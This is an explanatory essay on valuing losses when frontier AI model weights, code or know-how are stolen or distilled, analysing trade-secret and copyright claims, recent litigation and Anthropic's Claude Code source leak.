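# Valuing the loss when a frontier AI model is stolen: intellectual property, competition and customer trust

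## What can be taken from an AI developer, and what the owner loses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend large sums building one and earn the money back by selling access to it, mostly over the internet. Customers send requests and get answers, while the model itself stays on servers that the company controls. If someone copies the model, the company has lost something even though it can keep selling the same access as before. A court, an insurer or the company's own board may want that loss in dollars. Valuing it takes intellectual-property law, accounting and the economics of competition, and the methods from these fields can give very different figures for the same theft.

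### What there is to take

The most obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, explains why they matter more than most other things a developer stores. The weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into the model. A rival would need all three to reproduce the weights, but one who has copied them needs only the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training starts), which an engineer may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

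A thief can also modify a stolen model. Adapting an existing model takes far less skill and computing power than training a new one. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observed this about models whose weights are public, and the same holds for stolen weights.

Copying a stolen model's file costs almost nothing, but answering customers' requests takes a great deal of computing power, which the thief has to keep paying for just as the developer does. The thief may well pay more if it lacks the developer's software for running the model efficiently. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is serving customers, concludes that a competitor can serve the stolen model "at negligible marginal cost" and that the original provider's competitive advantage disappears entirely, but both claims seem too strong given these running costs.

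A thief also needs customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysts' note from June, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. It argues that switching costs last longer, because large customers have built Anthropic's coding tool into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software. This is an analyst's opinion about one company, but if it is right, switching costs also protect the victim of a theft, because a thief with an identical model still has to persuade those customers to move.

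Training code is the software that turns data into weights. A thief who has it can train a similar model without repeating much of the trial and error that went into the code. The thief still has to find the data, hire engineers who understand the code and pay for the training run, so stealing the code alone saves much less work and money than stealing the weights.

Research know-how is harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, excluding model weights and anything the field already knows. A single technique may exist at once in code, in an internal document and in a researcher's memory. Know-how can range in size from a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines to a few sentences overheard at a party.

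Whoever holds the weights has a working model at once. Know-how doesn't provide one, but it carries over from one model to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the technique before its publication would have had no model to sell, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on. To benefit, they would have needed either the computing power, data and engineers to train those models or a buyer who had them. The same know-how can therefore be worth very little to one taker and a great deal to another, which makes it hard to put a single price on it. Weights and know-how also overlap, since someone who studies the weights can recover some of the techniques behind them.

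Finally, a taker can copy a model's capabilities without breaking into the developer's systems, by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale. The taker needs access to the service, a model of its own to train, and the engineers and computing power to train it. The resulting model imitates some of the original's abilities.

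### What the owner loses

When a thief copies a model, the developer loses exclusivity, the ability to offer something that others cannot. It still has the weights and does not have to train the model again, so replacement cost does not work as a first estimate of the loss, although it would for a stolen lorry.

How much exclusivity the developer loses depends on what the taker does with the copy. If the taker never runs it, the developer's sales don't change and it loses almost no earnings, however much the model cost to build. If the taker uses the copy inside its own business, the developer loses at most one customer, plus whatever advantage the taker gains in building competing products. A taker that sells access cheaply does more damage, and one that posts the weights online does the most, because every rival can then get them.

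Exclusivity ends even without a theft, once rivals could lawfully offer the same capability. A theft can destroy only what is left of this exclusivity period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about the "shelf life" of know-how, which ends when something better replaces the technique or somebody else discovers it independently. They write that some advantages last only weeks and others perhaps years.

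There is some evidence on the length of this period for whole models, because several developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, puts the best of these open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones and finds that the gap has narrowed since January 2025. By contrast, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the theft of weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Months look closer to the truth for the capability of one commercial model, though years may be right for a state that cannot train such models itself, or for a body of know-how.

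The developer's loss can be larger or smaller than the thief's gain. A thief who publishes the weights out of spite may gain nothing yet destroy most of the developer's remaining advantage. One who quietly studies the copy may save a lot of money on research while the developer loses no sales. If the theft forces prices down, part of the developer's lost profit goes to customers as savings.

Stealing a model can also harm the public. Many of a model's safeguards, such as its refusals to help with dangerous requests, are in the weights, and a thief can remove them. Bengio and colleagues add that the thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to be careful. The resulting harm could exceed anything in the developer's accounts, but it falls on other people. Estimating it would also mean assigning probabilities to cyberattacks or weapons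 development, which has little in common with pricing a business asset. The figures for the worked case below therefore cover only the developer's loss and the taker's gain.

### The record so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. No confirmed case appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026.

RAND counted one leading model that leaked and could not be recovered, Meta's in 2023, and a second, less clear case from the French company Mistral, reported in January 2024. Whether these cases count as thefts depends on whether the term includes leaks. Criminal cases have so far involved assets other than the models themselves, such as the confidential files about Google's AI computing systems that a former engineer at the company copied.

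The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier model weights is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it seems. Copying weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer may never notice. A developer that does notice has a reason to keep quiet, because disclosure could worry customers and investors. Bengio and colleagues also report that security varies considerably between developers, that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that intruders have succeeded in related breaches, including one of Microsoft's email systems. Without a confirmed theft, there is no public record of an award or settlement for stolen frontier weights, so any estimate of the loss has to borrow its methods from disputes about other kinds of property.

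### The worked case

Those methods can be compared using a hypothetical theft with fixed numbers, in which the developer and the taker are both fictional companies.

| Fact of the invented case | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of developing the model | $2.0 billion |
| Release | 1 January |
| Taker copies the weights | 1 March |
| Developer's revenue from the model | $1.0 billion a month |
| Contribution margin | half of revenue, $0.5 billion a month |
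| Expected arrival of an equally capable free model | 1 July |
| Exclusivity left on the day of the theft | four months |

Contribution margin is revenue minus the costs that rise and fall with sales. For an AI service, the largest of these is usually the computing power used to answer customers' requests. Fixed costs, such as research already done, are not subtracted. Contribution margin is the right measure here because a developer that loses a sale loses the revenue but saves the cost of serving that customer. In the worked case, the developer therefore loses fifty cents for each dollar of lost revenue.

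Without the theft, the developer would expect to earn a contribution of 4 × $0.5 billion = $2.0 billion between 1 March and 1 July. The theft puts part of this at risk, because the developer has yet to earn it. The development cost is also $2.0 billion, but only by coincidence, and the theft does not change it because the developer paid it before the release.

The developer keeps earning after 1 July, but from that day the stolen copy gives its holder nothing that everyone else cannot download, apart from any customers it has already drawn away. The six months between the model's release and that of a free equal is consistent with a lag of less than a year. The development cost is on the high side compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give for a leading model. However, the computing power used to train frontier models has been growing roughly fivefold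 a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so a bill in the billions is plausible for a newer one.

### Purpose, date and counterfactual

These facts alone do not determine the loss, because the estimate also depends on what it is for. In a lawsuit, the owner wants compensation or wants the taker to hand over its gains. A judge passing sentence needs a measure of how serious the crime was. An insurer pays only for the kinds of loss the policy covers, over the period it names.

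A company sets its security budget before any theft has happened, so the relevant figure is the expected loss, which is the probability of a theft multiplied by its cost. If a theft would cost $1 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is $20 million a year, and a safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to $10 million a year to the company. A board can reasonably include possible losses that it could never prove in court.

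The valuation date matters because forecasts can be wrong. On 1 March, the developer in the worked case expects four more months of exclusivity. Suppose the free model is released two months early, on 1 May. An estimate based only on what people knew on the day of the theft would still put $2.0 billion of contribution at stake, while one made with hindsight would put the figure at $1.0 billion. Both approaches are defensible. The first treats the theft as the taking of an asset, which had a value on that day whatever happened afterwards. The second measures what the owner actually lost.

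In practice, most of the argument is likely to be about the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the theft. Actual loss is the profit the owner would have earned without the theft minus the profit it did earn, and only the profit it did earn appears in its books. Last month's sales are an unreliable guide to what it would have earned, because sales can fall for other reasons. Suppose the developer's revenue falls from $1.0 billion to $0.8 billion in April, reducing its contribution by $100 million. If a rival launched a good model that month, and this would have cut revenue to $0.85 billion anyway, the theft accounts for only $50 million of the lost revenue and $25 million of the lost contribution.

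Measuring the loss only by the fall in sales can also understate it. If revenue stays at $1.0 billion in a month when it would otherwise have grown to $1.2 billion, the developer has lost $100 million of contribution.

The taker's gain also depends on what it would have done without the theft. A company that would have spent $2.0 billion building an equal model has saved that amount. If it would have waited for the free model instead, it has saved nothing on development but has gained four months' use of the stolen model. The value of those months depends on what the company could do with the model before July.

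## Claiming the loss as theft of a trade secret

The legal claim a developer brings affects how much of its loss it can recover, and from whom. The natural claim for copied weights is misappropriation of a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Since 2016, owners in the United States have been able to sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and they often add a similar claim under state law.

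Plaintiffs across all industries filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since the Act took effect. The law firm Beck Reed Riden cites this count, from the legal data company Lex Machina, in its commentary *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The firm adds that AI cases have risen sharply, but gives no number.

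AI companies sue over trade secrets partly because their other protections are weak, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, who also mentioned the fierce competition for engineers. A patent application normally makes the invention public, and US courts do not accept an AI system as the sole inventor of a patented invention or the sole creator of a copyrighted work. A trade secret needs no human creator, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Trade secret protection therefore suits model weights, which are produced by a training run.

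California also voids non-compete clauses, so an AI company there cannot stop an engineer from joining a rival. This may push employers towards trade-secret suits less than lawyers widely assume. The one study to test the idea, which Beck Reed Riden cites, found that the link between the ban and such suits faded after adjusting for the state's population.

### What counts as a secret

Section 1839 of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, in GovInfo's official text, defines a trade secret. The definition covers almost any technical or business information in any form, so weights, training code and an unwritten technique can all qualify. The owner has to show that the information is valuable because it is not generally known or easy to find out by proper means, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

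Before 2016, the test for a trade secret was whether the public knew the information. Congress changed the test to whether people who could profit from the information knew it. A training technique that every frontier developer uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside those companies has heard of it.

Weights that the developer has never released easily meet this part of the test. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* concludes that frontier weights and the methods behind them "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret. To prove secrecy, a developer could produce storage and access records and a digital fingerprint that identifies the exact file.

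Training code usually mixes the developer's own work with open-source software. The developer would have to separate the two, for example with records of who wrote which lines and when. It could also claim the way it combined the components, since a unique combination can be a trade secret even if each part is public.

Know-how is the hardest to claim because the developer must first say exactly what it is. In *T2 Modus v. Williams-Arowolo* (2023), a Texas federal court held that labels such as "machine learning" were not specific enough on their own. A developer would need to write out the steps and settings of its technique and show that they were not already in the research literature. Legally required disclosures also limit its claim. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic) describes a California law that makes developers of publicly available generative AI post documentation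 about their training data. A court refused to block enforcement of the law while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it.

The next requirement is independent economic value, meaning value that comes from secrecy. For weights, a developer could show that customers pay for access and how much, and that no rival offers the same capability. For code, the developer could show how many engineering hours and failed training runs a rival would save. A high development cost helps show that the information is hard to reproduce, but it doesn't prove that it is still worth much. Potential value is enough, so a technique the developer has not yet used can qualify.

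This value can disappear while the weights are still secret. In the worked case, someone who copied the weights in August, after the free model arrived, could argue that the secrecy of the weights was no longer worth anything. The know-how behind them might still be valuable for the next model.

Finally, the developer must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Mayer Brown lists confidentiality agreements, staff training, security restrictions and exit interviews, and says the standard depends on the company's size, sophistication and industry. For weights, a court would probably also expect encryption, a short list of people with access, and alarms on large transfers. Code is harder to restrict because many engineers need it every day. Know-how is in people's heads, so the developer has to rely mostly on contracts, limiting who hears about which project, and reviewing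 researchers' papers before publication.

Internal AI assistants are a new weak point in security. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a law firm's alert, warns that an assistant with overly broad permissions can find and summarise files that an employee would never have found. The law does not require perfect security, so a theft does not by itself prove that the protection was unreasonable. But a defendant would probably compare the victim's security with that of other AI developers.

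### Improper means and the lawful routes

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Acquiring a secret is enough for liability if the taker knows, or has reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. In the worked case, the taker is therefore liable from 1 March, when it copies the weights, even if it never runs them. The developer could prove the copying with server logs, network records and any copy investigators find on the taker's machines.

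The statute gives competitors two lawful ways to obtain the same information. One is independent derivation, which means working it out for themselves. This is a weak defence for someone found with identical weights, because two separate training runs would not produce the same billions of numbers. It is much stronger for know-how, since researchers at different companies often have the same idea, and a rival with dated notes of its own experiments may well win. The free model in the worked case was also derived independently, so the developer cannot claim for sales it loses after 1 July only because that model exists.

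The other route is reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. This includes studying weights that a developer has chosen to publish, but not recovering training techniques from stolen weights, because those weights were not obtained lawfully.

Unauthorised distillation is somewhere in between, and no court has yet decided whether it counts as lawful reverse engineering. Beck Reed Riden thinks *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) could help developers. The defendants in that case used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote.

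### When an employee takes secrets to a rival

An intruder who copies weights from a server has plainly used improper means. The AI cases so far have mostly involved employees who changed jobs, where it is harder to hold the new employer liable.

In August 2025 xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted in writing to stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). Li has denied wrongdoing. The court found that xAI was likely to succeed against him and temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer.

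xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost twice. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the claim because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote, as Courthouse News reported. xAI's lawyers had argued that they could find evidence of OpenAI's role only once it had to hand over documents, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. The early order against Li had also hurt the case. As Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, pointed out, Li never started work at OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used what he took.

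The second version centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it for good in June, finding that employers routinely ask candidates about past work (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). A company that hears a secret without seeking it has not acquired it in the legal sense. OpenAI then argued that xAI had sued in bad faith and asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of OpenAI's legal fees.

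Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns hardware secrets and makes much more specific allegations. Apple says a former engineer used a login flaw to download dozens of files while working for OpenAI, and that OpenAI's hardware chief asked job candidates to bring actual parts to interviews. OpenAI denies the allegations and has accused one of its own former employees of taking more than a hundred confidential files before returning to Apple. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's secrets (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI had agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continued (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026).

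A developer whose weights reach a rival through someone the rival has hired would therefore need evidence that the rival asked for the weights, knowingly took them or ran them. Running a frontier model takes many servers and several engineers, so a company could hardly do it by accident. But it is difficult to show from outside that a company has run the model, and Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be one of the hardest questions in such cases.

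### What a court can award

Under the Act, the court can award damages for the owner's actual loss and then add any part of the taker's unjust enrichment that the actual loss does not already include.

Suppose a theft costs a developer $30 million in profit on sales that went to the taker. The taker earns $10 million on those sales and another $5 million from customers who would never have bought from the developer. The court can award the $30 million plus the $5 million, for a total of $35 million. Adding the $10 million would count the same sales twice.

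Unjust enrichment can also include research costs that the taker avoided, which could be as much as $2.0 billion in the worked case. State laws differ, though. New York, for instance, does not allow avoided development costs as damages, according to Mayer Brown, so the choice of law can matter more than any detail of the accounts.

The court can award a reasonable royalty instead of damages for loss and enrichment. This is the licence fee that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed before the taking. The federal Act provides for a royalty for unauthorised disclosure or use, but does not mention acquisition. On a plain reading, a taker who copied the weights but never ran or shared them would owe no royalty, and the developer would have lost no sales. The developer could therefore win the case and still recover little, unless the court counted the research costs the taker avoided.

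If the taker acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add exemplary damages, which punish the taker, of up to twice the award. The $35 million in the example could become $105 million. Such awards are uncommon. Mayer Brown reports that courts granted punitive damages in nearly 10 per cent of the trade-secret cases in which they awarded any damages between 2021 and 2023, and the average was almost $20 million.

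The winner can also recover legal fees if the taker acted wilfully and maliciously, or if the other side brought its claim in bad faith. Contracts with employees and contractors must include or refer to a notice that they may report suspected crimes to the authorities in confidence. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee or contractor, though the rule does not stop it from seeking them from a rival company.

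### Injunctions and time limits

An injunction, a court order to stop using the secret, may be worth more to a developer than damages because it can preserve what is left of the exclusivity period. The developer in the worked case has four months of exclusivity left, but trade-secret cases in federal district courts took about 27.8 months on average to reach a verdict between 2018 and 2022, according to Mayer Brown. Only a preliminary injunction, which applies during the case, could protect those four months. In cases that ended between 2021 and 2023, courts granted 220 preliminary injunctions and refused 164.

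The court can also order the taker to take steps such as securing or returning copies. A developer might ask for the destruction of any model built with the stolen material. Quinn Emanuel notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has required this in privacy cases, and that private plaintiffs have asked for it too. In exceptional circumstances, where an injunction would be unfair, the court can let the taker keep using the secret if it pays a royalty, but only for as long as the court could have banned the use.

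In extraordinary circumstances, the court can order officers to seize property without warning the holder. The full text of the Act at WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists strict conditions, including that the holder must actually have the secret and be likely to evade an ordinary order, and that the applicant must not have publicised its request. The court must normally hold a hearing within seven days. Seizure would suit a case where a former employee has the weights on a drive at home and the developer finds out in time.

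The owner has three years to sue from the day it discovers the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A developer that learned of a theft long after it happened might therefore still be able to sue. But if it had ignored a clear warning in its logs, a court could count the three years from that warning. Continued use of the secret by whoever took it does not start a new three-year period.

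### When the stolen weights are published

Whoever posts stolen weights online is liable for disclosing them, even if the posting destroys the secret. If the taker in the worked case posted them on 1 April, that would put at risk the developer's remaining three months of exclusivity and the $1.5 billion contribution expected from them. A company might be able to pay part of that, but an individual could not.

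Suing the website that hosts the file is difficult. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual-property law. Congress specified that the 2016 trade-secret provisions do not count as intellectual-property law under other federal statutes, so the exception probably does not apply. The developer would have to rely on the site's own rules or try a copyright takedown notice.

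People who download the weights after they are posted are liable only if the weights are still secret and they know, or have reason to know, that the weights were stolen. A rival that downloads them an hour after the posting, having read that they were stolen, has a weak defense. Once the weights have spread widely, trade-secret law probably doesn't stop newcomers from using them.

The closest precedent is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), which concerned a program that defeated DVD encryption and had spread across the internet. A California appeals court refused a preliminary injunction against a man who had reposted the program, because the information had probably stopped being secret by then. The court also said that posting a secret online does not necessarily destroy its secrecy if the posting is so obscure or brief that the relevant people do not learn of it.

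A developer therefore has a strong reason to act within hours. Getting the file removed early may keep the weights secret, and telling known downloaders that the weights are stolen makes it hard for them to claim ignorance later. It is less clear what happens to a company that builds a product on a free model and only later learns where it came from. The law firm Beck Reed Riden raises this question about a model distilled in breach of a developer's terms and then released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The "reason to know" test was based on the assumption that secrets pass between identifiable people, and the firm doubts that it fits weights anyone can download.

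### Europe, China and takers abroad

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret almost as US law does and also permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. National courts can base damages on the owner's lost profits, the taker's unfair profits and, where appropriate, non-economic harm. They can instead set a lump sum based on at least the royalties the taker would have owed. The Directive does not require punitive damages, so the same theft could bring a much smaller award than in the United States. Member states set their own limitation periods of up to six years.

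China protects trade secrets under its Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Courts base damages on the owner's loss or the infringer's gain, and can award up to five times that amount in serious and malicious cases. If neither figure can be established, they can award up to 5 million yuan, or roughly $700,000. An owner who shows that the defendant had access to the secret and used substantially the same information can shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

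US law can apply to a foreign taker if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States, and copying files from an American server would probably qualify. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld the use of the Act against a Chinese radio maker for sales outside the United States. Damages would be hard to collect, though, if the taker has no US assets and its home courts will not enforce the judgment. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, told the New York Times in June 2026 that distillation abroad would be "very challenging" to address through a US court, and the same difficulty applies to stolen weights.

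The US International Trade Commission can block imports that rely on stolen secrets, wherever the theft happened, even without jurisdiction over the foreign company. But its power covers only physical products, so it could stop a device with the stolen model inside but not a foreign website that sells access to the model. Its investigations took 17.6 months on average between 2018 and 2022, more than four times as long as the exclusivity left in the worked case.

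## Claiming it as copyright infringement, and how the two claims differ

Copyright does not depend on secrecy. If the taker in the worked case posts the stolen weights online, the developer's trade-secret claim gets weaker as the file spreads. A copyright in the weights would still bind everyone who downloads them, including people who do not know the file is stolen. But it is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, and no court appears to have decided the question.

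Copyright protects the particular way someone has expressed something, but not the underlying ideas or information. Suppose a rival reads a developer's stolen training code, learns a technique from it and writes its own program to do the same thing. The rival has used a trade secret, but it has probably not infringed copyright, because it did not copy the code.

### Do weights have an author?

US copyright arises automatically when a person creates an original work and records it in some lasting form. The work needs only a little creativity, but effort cannot replace it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused copyright to the white pages of a telephone directory because listing subscribers alphabetically took no creativity, however much work it involved. Spending $2.0 billion on its model therefore does not entitle the developer in the worked case to a copyright.

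The author must also be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that listed his AI system as its only author, and the US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court sided with the Office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Office has required a human author since at least 1973, according to the law-school coursebook *Copyright Spring 2025* (Picker, 2025).

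*Thaler* concerned an AI system's output. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply the same reasoning to the model itself. The Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an AI system to a customer who tells an artist what a picture should show but leaves the artist to decide how to show it. Henderson and Lemley argue that the engineers who train a model are in much the same position, because they choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the model's billions of numbers.

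Even a human author cannot hold copyright in a procedure, system or method of operation, and weights look a lot like one because they determine how a computer turns an input into an output. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) identifies a similar obstacle in EU law. A component is not original under that law if its technical function dictates its form, and a weight can only take the form of a number.

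The argument for copyright starts from the choices a developer's staff make in training, such as which texts go into the data, which answers to reward and what manner the model should have. Kluwer Copyright Blog suggests that such high-level control could be enough for authorship, though it calls the point debatable. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the question as open.

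An old precedent also supports giving copyright to something a machine made under human direction. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, chosen his costume and arranged the light. *Thaler* leaves room for this argument because, as Gatto (2026) notes in *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?*, the decision did not settle how much human involvement is enough.

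But a photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like, whereas an engineer cannot predict the value of any weight. Training the same model twice from different random starting points produces different weights but broadly similar behaviour. The engineer's choices therefore shape the model's behaviour much more than its weights, and copyright does not protect that behaviour because it is functional.

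A developer could also compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an appeals court held that copying object code infringes copyright even though it is not written for people to read. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from text a programmer wrote, while weights have no such human-written source.

A developer could also claim the weights as a compilation or a compressed copy of the training data. But most of that data belongs to other people, and the United States has no separate right in databases. The argument would also be dangerous for the developer, because it would help authors and publishers who are suing AI companies partly on the theory that models contain copies of their works.

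The case against copyright in weights looks stronger than the case for it, at least in the United States, but developers have still tried to claim it. After the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to people hosting them. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices, so no court had to decide whether it owned a copyright in the weights.

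### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU has a right that rewards investment instead of creativity. Under a 1996 directive, anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. A developer that has spent $2.0 billion could easily show investment.

A developer claiming the EU database right would struggle to show that its weights are a database. The Database Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The right also requires substantial investment, and in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on collecting, checking or presenting data counts towards this, but money spent on creating it does not. Training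 costs would probably not count, because training creates the weights. The right is also open only to makers based in the EU, which would normally exclude a US developer. No court appears to have applied it to model weights.

A British rule seems to fit weights better. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The copyright lasts 50 years. A developer that assembled the data, hired the engineers and paid for the training run could argue that it made those arrangements.

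A developer relying on the UK's rule for computer-generated works would still have to show that model weights are original, and that they are a literary work or another kind of work covered by the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. British courts now look for the author's own creative choices, which are hard to find in a work that by definition has no human author. The rule may also be abolished, an option the government raised in a consultation it opened in December 2024.

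### Source code and the Claude Code leak

Source code has a much stronger claim to copyright than the weights do, because the law treats computer programs as literary works and people have traditionally written them. Henderson and Lemley consider the software around a model the part most likely to be protected by copyright. But that protection does little to protect the weights indirectly, because a thief can usually run them with other software.

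On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with Claude models. A routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive held about 512,000 lines of code but no model weights or customer data. Anthropic blamed human error and said there had been no security breach.

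Nobody had stolen the code, so Anthropic had no thief to sue. Within hours, copies had spread across GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and Anthropic would have had difficulty arguing that the code was still a trade secret. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that this was the second leak of Claude Code in just over a year, and that it came days after the company had accidentally revealed an unreleased model. A defendant could cite both earlier incidents as evidence that Anthropic had not taken reasonable measures to keep its secrets.

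Anthropic used copyright instead. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website can avoid liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner sends a takedown notice. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the material infringes, but the sender does not have to prove that it owns a valid copyright, so a notice is useful even for code whose copyright is doubtful. If the person who posted the material objects, the website normally restores it after about two weeks unless the sender sues.

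Anthropic's request initially disabled about 8,100 repositories, the project folders in which GitHub users keep code. Many were legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). The 8,100 in that title probably refers to repositories rather than notices, since a single notice can cover many repositories.

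A takedown removes copies of the code but not what people have learned from it. The leaked files described dozens of features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not released, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic code crisis creates copyright contradiction* points out that rivals could compare the code with their own to close the gap in coding performance. A rival that did this without copying code would probably not infringe copyright, so Anthropic could not recover the resulting loss through a copyright claim.

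### When a model wrote the code

Claude Code may also have weaker copyright protection than ordinary software. Jenkins quotes a report that "around 90% of Claude Code is written with Claude Code". The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* found that the people consulted broadly agreed that material generated wholly by AI has no copyright, but disagreed about how much a person must contribute to be an author.

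Whether an engineer holds copyright in a program written with AI can depend on how they used the AI. An engineer who designs the program's structure, rejects several drafts and rewrites the parts that matter probably has a copyright in at least some of the result. If the engineer types a one-sentence request and accepts whatever comes back, a practice known as vibe coding, they probably have none. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs* (2026) warns that a program written entirely by vibe coding might not be copyrightable.

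*Vibe Coding Authorship*, a legal essay, takes a middle position. It criticises the Copyright Office's approach as too restrictive and argues that a person's original selection and arrangement can support a copyright even when a model writes the program. US law already treats some collections this way. In 2023 the Office registered a comic book with AI-generated pictures, protecting the human author's text and the overall arrangement but not the individual pictures.

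A copyright of this kind covers much less than the whole program. Suppose people wrote a tenth of the 512,000 lines and a model wrote the rest without creative human input. A rival that copied everything would infringe the copyright in about 51,000 lines and perhaps in the arrangement of the code. It could then replace those lines and keep most of the other 461,000. It could also argue that most of its profit came from code in which Anthropic had no rights. The real division is unlikely to be so clear, and the developer would need records of who or what wrote each part. When the developer registers the code, it must also disclose substantial AI-generated parts to the Copyright Office and exclude them from its claim.

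AI also makes it much easier to rewrite a program. Hours after the leak, the developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite Claude Code in a different programming language, Python. The result, Claw-Code, attracted 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub in a day, according to Mondaq's *AI code leak exposes the fault lines of copyright*.

Translating a program can infringe its copyright, just as translating a novel can. Companies that want to imitate a program safely have traditionally used two teams. The first studies the program and describes what it does, and the second writes a new one from the description without seeing the original code. That separation is harder to show when an AI tool has worked from the original. No court has ruled on Claw-Code, and it was still online when Jenkins wrote about it a month after the leak.

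### What copyright damages would add

As in trade-secret law, the owner can recover its actual damages plus any of the infringer's profits not already counted in those damages, but copyright makes the profits easier to claim. The owner only has to prove the infringer's revenue from the infringement. The infringer must then prove its costs and show which part of the profit came from something else.

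If copyright protected the weights, the developer in the worked case could therefore claim whatever part of its $2.0 billion contribution the theft destroyed, plus any extra profit the taker made. Otherwise, the developer would get nothing under copyright law for the copying of the weights.

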